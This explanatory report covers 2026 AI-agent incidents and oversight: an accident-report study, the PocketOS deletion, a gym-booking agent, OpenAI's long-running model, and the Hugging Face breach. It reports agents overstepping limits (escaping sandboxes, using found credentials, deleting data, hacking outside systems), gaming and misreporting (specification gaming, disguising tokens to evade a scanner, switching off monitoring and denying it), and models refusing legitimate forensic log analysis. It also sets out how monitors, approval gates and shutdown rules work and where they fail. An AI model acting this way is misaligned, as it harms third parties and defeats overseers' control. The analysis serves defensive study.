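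Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage. The collection helps show how agents go wrong, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many accidents went unreported.

The researchers traced causes to the model, the harness and the user, counting a report under each cause that applied. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. The most common model failure was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). Some of these errors were small. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because "~" stands for the home directory in shell commands. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an instruction, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of the model's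 context during a long session. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports.

In 77 of the reports that involved the harness, its rules covered its own file tools but not shell commands. An agent blocked from reading a file with those tools can often print it from the shell instead. Filters on the wording of commands failed in 52 reports, because a program can delete a file in many ways and a filter has to recognise each one.

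Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the full set of 290 reports, or about 28%. Users had switched off the approval prompts, which Zhong and colleagues put down to approval fatigue. The 80 reports may include weaknesses that never hurt anyone, so 28% is not the share of accidents caused by automatic approval. The study also doesn't establish how many people approve automatically, so it can't show whether they have more accidents than others. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, an approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

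Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused damage that nobody could fully repair, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so users can't count on the agent to report its own accidents.

Zhong and colleagues propose making the damage reversible. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, takes a snapshot after each command, and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive locations. Like the Caper system, it lets a command run and then examines the result. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agents took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them.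 On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

YoloFS could not have restored PocketOS's volume, which was on another company's servers. It might have helped earlier, when the agent opened the file containing the token, if that file was somewhere YoloFS guards.

### The gym booking that the agent could not reverse

An agent can also harm someone who has nothing to do with it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

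The directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The user wanted a place in the class, and the agent's method fitted that request if we ignore its effect on other people.

The company that ran the agent controlled most of the safeguards discussed for PocketOS. In the gym case, the user could not back up the waiting list, and the missing limit was presumably in the gym's software, which should not let one member's assistant alter another member's place. Gym staff could perhaps have restored the customer's place by hand. A system may let an agent remove something but not put it back, so whoever gives an agent permission to remove things needs to know who can restore them.

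### Letting agents read freely but not delete

One way to apply these lessons is to give an agent different freedoms for different kinds of action. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) describes such a design for agents that look after systems on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. He assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so no safeguard can depend on the model behaving well.

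| Action | Development | Staging | Live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Someone is notified | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

The agent has no direct connection to the systems it manages. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks the caller's identity, the tool requested and the exact values supplied. The values matter because an agent that may not delete a shop's checkout service could still take it offline by reducing the number of running copies to zero. The sample policy therefore forbids setting that number to zero. Separate tool servers hold the credentials, so the agent has no token to find. Kubernetes then applies its own rules to each change, and these still apply if the agent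 gets past the gateway with a stolen token.

Suppose an alert reports rising errors in the checkout service. The agent reads the logs without asking anyone and proposes a restart. The gateway holds the request and shows an engineer the exact command, the reason for it and a preview of its effects. The engineer's approval covers only that command and expires if unused.

Under these rules, the PocketOS agent would have needed approval even to delete a staging volume. It could not have deleted the live one at all, because the decision would depend on what the volume was, not on what the agent believed it was. However, Podala Narasimha's sample rule against deletion covers two types of running program but not storage volumes, so a team that copied it would have to rely on the agent's other permissions to stop a deletion like PocketOS's. He describes his samples as illustrative.

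The design makes the agent less useful when unattended work is most attractive. At three in the morning, it can work out why a live service is failing, but it can't restart the service until someone wakes up and approves. It also can't delete old data from a full disk, though that may be the right fix. It can prepare the change for a person to apply. Podala Narasimha acknowledges the risk that frequent requests will bring back approval fatigue.

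Keeping the rules up to date also takes work, because they sit in several tools and have to be consistent. Even the paper's own examples don't quite match. The table lets an agent make changes in development without approval, but the sample policy, read literally, permits restarts only in live systems, with approval, and blocks anything it doesn't list, so a restart in development would fail. A team would have to find such mismatches by testing, and test again whenever it added a tool. The gateway also blocks any outside tool whose description has changed until someone reviews it, which protects against tampering but adds work to routine updates.

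Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so we don't yet know how much harm the design prevents or how much it slows the work. The 290 reports give some reason to doubt fixed rules. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of them. In some, the rules allowed too much, and in others they blocked legitimate work until users turned the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Developers would find it harder to switch off rules that a central team enforces on the servers, but they would have good reason to ask for exceptions.

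### Is the risk new?

Some security professionals think little about these incidents is specific to AI. TechRadar's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast, argues that an agent works with an employee's access and within whatever limits that person remembered to set, so the same agent poses different risks depending on who uses it. On this view, companies already have much of what they need, such as regular access reviews and the checklist for cancelling a departing employee's accounts, but they should first find out which agents they are running.

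This explains most of the damage at PocketOS. The token had too much power before any agent found it. Crane could have used it to delete the volume by accident, or a thief could have done so deliberately. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April used the same command, apparently without an agent. The lack of a delay and the loss of the backups along with the volume would have hurt PocketOS no matter who sent the request.

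It explains less well why the agent sent the request at all. An ordinary script would have stopped with an error message when it met a mismatched credential. The agent looked for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it for something nobody had requested. The agent in the gym case also got around a restriction. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which the agent searched for other tokens after a login error. Abdelwahab says that an agent acts on its interpretation of a task and may not understand, as an engineer would, what "production" means to a business.

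Several of the security specialists interviewed for ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* take this behaviour seriously. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says the danger rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long task with a difficult goal and leaves it unattended. Paul Cragg of NormCyber wants limits in the systems an agent connects to, because instructions to the agent can't guarantee anything. Even TechRadar's contributor concedes that in one of three incidents he discusses from the summer of 2026, the agents did something new by building their own way out of a test environment.

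Only some of the accidents happen because an agent looks for a way around an obstacle, though. Many of the 290 reports describe plain errors, like that of the agent that wiped a home directory because of a "~". Careless people make the same kind of error, but usually more slowly.

The claim that agents create no new risk therefore seems too strong, even though old mistakes with access made the PocketOS deletion possible and so damaging. The disagreement affects how a company reviews access, because a list of the permissions PocketOS meant its agent to have would presumably have included staging but not the token. To find the token, someone would have had to search the machine for every credential a program there could read, including those left over from other jobs.

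## OpenAI's long-running model: monitoring a whole run instead of single actions

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff an unreleased model designed to work unattended for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In internal use it kept looking for ways around its restrictions, a behavior that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. It published the case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

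### A result for Slack that went to GitHub

The main example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a real improvement to the training method. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. A sandbox should have prevented the upload, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted its result.

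OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive records credited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little obvious harm, but OpenAI could not reverse it. The incident also resembles a prompt injection without an attacker, because text the agent read while working overrode its instructions.

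In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login token. The model then disguised the token and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

### How acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable run

OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. Its examples only partly support this. A check that compared the GitHub upload with the instruction to use only Slack could have blocked the upload without any other information about the run.

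Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a staff survey for the department heads and to keep individual answers private.

| Agent's action | Judged alone | Judged as part of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the survey answers | The task requires it | The agent now has private answers |
| Copies the comments into a new file without the names | A sensible precaution | Still harmless |
| Adds each person's team and start date, to sort the comments | An ordinary edit | Colleagues could work out who wrote what |
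| Attaches the file to the summary as an appendix | An ordinary edit | The summary now includes individual answers |
| Emails the summary to the department heads | The manager asked for this | The heads receive what the manager wanted kept private |

A single-action check could reasonably allow all five actions. A trajectory monitor, which reviews the run as it develops, could connect the start dates with the email and pause the session, if it ran before the email was sent. The two kinds of check overlap in practice. Claude Code's check, for example, evaluates one action at a time, but its input includes the agent's earlier tool calls.

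*AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases built on the same principle, each pairing a harmful goal with a series of steps that look plausible individually. The cases were chosen for that property, so they show that such runs are possible but not how common they are.

### What it costs to monitor a whole run

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens (the word fragments models process) per problem. A monitor that read such a run only once, at the end, would be too late to stop anything, but one that reread everything after each turn would process about 78 times as much text, assuming the turns were equally long.

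OpenAI's solution is to examine closely only the activity that looks suspicious. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes detectors that run constantly using little computing power and pass suspicious activity to reviewers that use more. OpenAI estimated that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads.

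By October the system had four layers, which OpenAI described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer in the second layer examines recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent reconstructs the full sequence of events only if the reviewer flags something. The staff survey run might therefore escape notice if the start dates went into the file long before the email. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn that lasts hours could leave a long gap between checks, and OpenAI is moving towards running them at most 30 minutes apart.

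The response takes time as well. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern. For the most urgent alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A real case in September went faster. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and that a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. That might be fast enough to interrupt an hour-long search for a weakness, but not a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

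Staff also have to be there to receive the alert. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reached people only during working hours, and that alerts for internal coding traffic were switched off. In those cases, an overnight run would depend on what the monitor could stop by itself.

False alarms accumulate over a long run. A monitor that checks after each of 154 turns and wrongly pauses 0.4% of the time would stop about 46% of harmless runs at least once, if its errors are independent. That 0.4% is the rate at which Anthropic's check blocked harmless actions in March. OpenAI gave no false alarm rate in its July article, but described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

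A false alarm can be more disruptive for an outside customer than for OpenAI's staff, who can inspect a paused session and let it continue. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, states that there is no general way to resume a conversation the system has stopped. It also warns that the monitor runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action.

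### The four changes, and why instructions get lost

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned earlier failures into new tests. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. It added the trajectory monitor, which can pause a session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including what the agent had done and when the monitor had intervened.

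The remaining change was to the model's training. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

Instructions can get lost when the harness summarises earlier parts of a long run. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), an outside study, tracked 20 project constraints through a conversation that was repeatedly summarised and continued. On average, 91% survived the first summary, 62% the second and 46% the third. The lost constraints included a client's veto of a particular database and a server location chosen to comply with privacy law. The model carried on with default choices without indicating that anything was missing.

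*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found heavier losses in records of real coding-agent runs, where no summariser it tested kept more than 28.6% of users' side constraints. Constraints survived more often when users repeated them, put them late in the conversation or worded them as direct, strict orders. Having a small model keep a separate list of the user's constraints also helped a lot.

*Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven families of models and found that agents that reliably refused a forbidden action would perform it after a summary dropped the rule. A summary written to help the agent continue its task can easily omit an old prohibition that isn't part of the current step.

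Training a model to remember instructions should help when the instruction is still in its context. It can't restore deleted text, although it might teach the model to write better summaries. OpenAI doesn't explain which kind of forgetting it found, or whether forgetting caused the GitHub submission. The model may have had both instructions available and followed the wrong one.

An agent that remembers an instruction can still misjudge how far it applies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Zorz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that agents had switched off safety monitoring during routine coding tasks and that one of them denied it.

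### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the misses to be low severity. It doesn't say how many environments it used or what share of the actions the monitor caught.

The model didn't always attempt the same thing again when OpenAI replayed the incidents, because models behave somewhat randomly and OpenAI could reconstruct the environments only imperfectly. A replay in which the model behaves well can't show whether the monitor would have caught the original misbehavior. OpenAI had also used observed failures to develop its new tests, so success on old incidents is weak evidence about new ones. And because the environments were chosen for the model's misbehavior, they are of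 little use for measuring how often the monitor interrupts harmless work.

The low-severity label is also questionable. In one of the misses, the model unnecessarily started a second agent with approvals switched off. In another, it logged into its user's other machines and tried to get into some colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. Someone rating the attempt instead of the outcome might well rate that third miss as more severe.

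OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs, which the company doesn't give. If 300 independent runs pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate assumes the monitor would have noticed every failure. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

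### Independent tests of trajectory monitors

*The Oversight Gap* (2026), an outside study, tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. Anyone who wants to use a monitor on overnight runs therefore has to test it on runs of that length.

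In one part of the experiment, the records of good and bad sessions were indistinguishable by design, so monitors scored about 50% at every length. Real monitors have a milder version of this problem whenever the evidence of harm lies outside the record, such as what a remote server did with a request.

*HINTBench* (2026) tests monitors in a setting closer to OpenAI's case. The users' requests are harmless and nobody is attacking the agent, but some runs still end in an improper payment or a destructive operation. The monitor has to decide whether a completed run was unsafe and identify the risky steps. Identifying those steps would help someone who finds a paused session in the morning and has to work out what went wrong.

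A monitor also has to receive the run. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the internal coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found ways to delay or disable monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found that very basic manipulation fooled the monitors.

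### Whether the failures had to happen in real use

OpenAI's main conclusion is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, supports this conclusion. It found no general, tested theory of how these agents deteriorate, so developers can't safely infer behaviour over a week from behaviour over ten minutes.

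Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, though not always better. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

One objection is that the first failures then affect real systems and other people. OpenAI had limited who could use the model, but the model could still reach the public internet once it got past the sandbox. OpenAI says the GitHub submission happened during an internal evaluation. Running the same contest with no route to the internet might have revealed the model's persistence without letting it publish anything.

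Some of OpenAI's later work supports the objection. The company now has auditing agents that vary tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, partly because some failures are too rare or too serious to wait for in deployment. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries, similar to the July case. More adversarial testing could probably have found some of those failures earlier, though nobody can say how many.

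The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that learning from deployment can work, but only if the developer uses the failures to find the underlying problem. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he compares patching issues one at a time to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI's changes include both kinds of fix. Training a model to retain instructions addresses a general weakness, while a test built from one incident may catch little beyond similar incidents. The later case of the disabled alerts suggests that how agents interpret limits was still a problem.

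By November OpenAI had moved towards containing failures before they could reach anyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argued that frontier models should train without live internet access. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. Staff still use the models for practical work, so failures that appear only then can still affect real systems.

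## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: alerts that did not lead to a stop

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems without being told to. They exploited weaknesses they had discovered themselves and used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI's staff had already noticed something wrong three times, first in late May, but each time the work continued or soon resumed.

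The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had left out several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions it uses for customers could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test, so a customer's agent should be much safer than these were. But one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, and the failures that matter most for other companies happened among the people who received the alerts. A firm whose agents answer customers' emails also has to decide who is told about a strange log entry and whether that person may switch the agents off.

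### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they learned to use it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
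|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages on the package service, then used it to reach the internet | In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened an incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
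| 8–10 July | Got back online, started a new message board and shared Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | The security tool raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
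| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

After the restart on 7 July, the agents took about a day to reach the internet again, through a different weakness OpenAI didn't yet know about.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, OpenAI linked the breach to its agents when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside provider. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service through its own investigation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the attack on 11 July. By OpenAI's account, the delay was nine days,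 and the public announcement came on the tenth day.

### Where the response broke down

To deal with a misbehaving agent, an organisation has to record what the agent does, detect problems, escalate them to someone with the authority to act, and stop the agent. In this breach, all four steps went wrong to some degree, some more than others.

Recording worked best, as OpenAI could later reconstruct many of the events to the minute, and it gave outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, many of the agents had used the same credential for the package service, so a login there would not by itself have shown which agent was acting. The investigators also found that some of the agents' communication was missing from the data they had. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its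 commands. The disguises were small in scale, and OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its own monitors read.

Detection was worse. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The alerts it did get came from side effects, namely a scan of the internal network, a crashed server and unusual requests to an identity system. The attack on Hugging Face triggered none of them. The alert on 19 July came six days after that attack ended and concerned separate activity inside OpenAI.

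The most serious failure was in escalation, because people inside the company already had the important facts. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet the leaders of the 5 July response were not aware of the message board or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the problem as a break-in at one server, so they fixed the vulnerability, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board.

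Restarting the tests was defensible for someone who knew only about the server, but anyone who also knew that agents had been cooperating and getting online for six weeks would have had good reason to expect them to look for another hole. OpenAI now says this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Under its new procedure, unauthorised coordination between agents is a reason to escalate. The procedure is also meant to settle who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts, so the account of who knew what comes only from OpenAI.

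Even when the right information reached someone, the agents kept running. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice given on 27 June, but a network scan may have looked unremarkable in a hacking test. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's protected stores, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of the machine hosting their isolated environment.

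Stopping everything took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and that the investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

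Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach probably depends on how early it came. Action in May might have produced a different model, because the research model was still in training while agents used the first message board, and the training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Stopping one test on 27 June might only have delayed the trouble until the next test of the same model.

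### The scale responders had to deal with

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The first message on the board was a request for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. A responder who had looked at it on the first evening would have found a few dozen agents swapping advice on how to cheat in a test. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack.

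Reading all 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. METR and Redwood had three people on OpenAI's premises for six days. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable, and they warn that they may have missed some relevant activity.

Hugging Face had less information because it could see only what reached its own systems. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attacker. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and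 13 July.

Hugging Face also wanted a model to help read the logs, but the first ones it tried refused. Tom's Hardware identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, and explains that the logs contained real attack commands. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that these models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It now advises other firms to choose and test such a model before they need it, which would keep refusals from delaying them during an attack.

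### The 30-minute rule

The breach led OpenAI to adopt its rule that staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, and these now page staff at any hour.

On 27 June the test continued because the responders found no reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they could hardly have found one, since the network scan was real and they had correctly traced it to the agents. But the rule would have helped only if someone had classed the scan as severe, and hacking tests produce a lot of activity that would look severe anywhere else.

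CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but as OpenAI worded it, people have to pause it. Since the alert may take 30 minutes to reach them, an agent could keep running for an hour before they stop it, even if everyone meets the targets.

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 180 in half an hour, so 700 such agents would take 126,000. Inside Hugging Face's systems, the real attack was much slower. If all 17,600 actions fell within the two and a half days that the agents spent there, the group averaged about 147 per half hour. If the actions were spread over the five dates from 9 to 13 July, the average was about 73. Both averages leave out whatever the agents did elsewhere, and they hide bursts of activity.

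A few actions can be enough to do harm. On 26 June, the agents created a second administrator account 22 minutes after they first used a flaw in the package service. On 11 July, 26 minutes after the agents first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's systems, one of them had posted the credentials for the others to use. A pause after 30 minutes would have been too late to prevent either.

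The rule could still have prevented most of what followed. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server more than 11 hours after they first obtained those credentials, and took almost 13 more hours to gain administrator-level control over several groups of servers. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. So the rule can limit how far a break-in spreads, but it can't be expected to prevent one.

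Pausing the agents doesn't undo what they have set up. In July they installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and such a program keeps running after the agents stop. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to stop the run, replace credentials and remove leftover programs.

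The rule may not have worked as intended on 20 September. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training that day and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Diario TI reports that a person reviewed what appears to be the same case 18 minutes after it began. Both accounts could be right if the reviewer started promptly but took a long time to act. A two-hour delay would far exceed what the rule allows if the alert counted as severe. No court has tested the allegation.

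### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. In August it was also working on a way to end a test if the staff it paged didn't respond within a short time.

The dates support the idea, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend. The last arrived just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI hasn't said whether the timing slowed anyone down, but a company that leaves agents running over a weekend needs to be able to respond to alerts then too.

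But an automatic stop will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and it will interrupt more if each alert stops more agents. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose one experiment has 30,000 agents, and the monitor raises a false severe alert for one agent in 10,000. The experiment will have three false alarms on average, and a 95% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If any alert stops the whole experiment, hardly any experiments will finish. If an alert freezes only the agent concerned, each experiment will lose about three runs.

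Freezing one agent would have achieved little in July because hundreds of others had the same information. A company could freeze each agent as soon as it sets off an alert, and stop the whole group once ten have done so. If experiments average three false alarms each, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one experiment in 900, while an attack by 700 agents should easily set off more than ten alerts if the monitor works at all. The one-in-900 estimate assumes that false alarms are independent, but a quirk in the test could trigger the same false alarm in every agent that meets it. One agent acting alone could also do serious damage without triggering the group stop.

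How much harm stopping an agent does also depends on its work. OpenAI could pause ExploitGym and lose little more than time. A deployed agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's database might leave it unusable, so it may be better to remove the agent's network access or credentials first and let a person decide what to do next. Pausing research can still be expensive. OpenAI says its response to the breach, which included holding back its largest planned training run, caused significant cost and delay.

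The agents must not be able to tamper with whatever triggers the stop. On 19 July they obtained the security tool's credentials. OpenAI doesn't report that they used them, but an agent able to disable the monitor could also prevent an automatic shutdown that relied on it.

### Faster and slower responses elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in late July. It was running an OpenAI model in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, when the model began using real accounts and services outside the simulation. The model also set up a server on the public internet, but the server didn't work as intended. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

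On 19 July OpenAI had taken more than five times as long just to begin stopping its tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a week before the institute's alert, and anyone testing its models had reason to be nervous. The hour also excludes the time the model spent outside the range before it was detected. Still, the institute chose to stop after an ambiguous signal during a hacking test, similar to the one OpenAI had on 27 June.

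The slowest case involved an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. During training, an experimental OpenAI model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to a non-public part of the service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and credentials. According to OpenAI, it didn't reach patient records.

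The model gained access on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Faster monitoring would have shortened only the delay before OpenAI knew. OpenAI then took at least ten days to report the case, during which the government couldn't check its systems or replace the stolen credentials. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and acknowledged that it should have shared its first findings sooner. On 4 October the number of affected Australian bodies rose from four to five, with the addition of the National Parks and Wildlife Service in New South Wales.

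Companies don't agree on which cases they have to report. In another case, OpenAI's agents exchanged thousands of messages on a public German wiki. OpenAI said in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour, especially when it falls short of a conventional security breach. The company said it was working on a disclosure framework.

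The California lawsuit claims that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told the attorney general's office of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may have been minor, which would explain part of the difference.

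Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape before the July breach, while assuring the public that it tested its models under constant oversight. OpenAI's timeline supports the claim that it missed signs. It is harder to establish whether anyone ignored them, because the people who saw the messages in May and the people who restarted the tests in July may never have shared what they knew. In a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

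## Why the Hugging Face agents acted as they did, and how far anyone can tell

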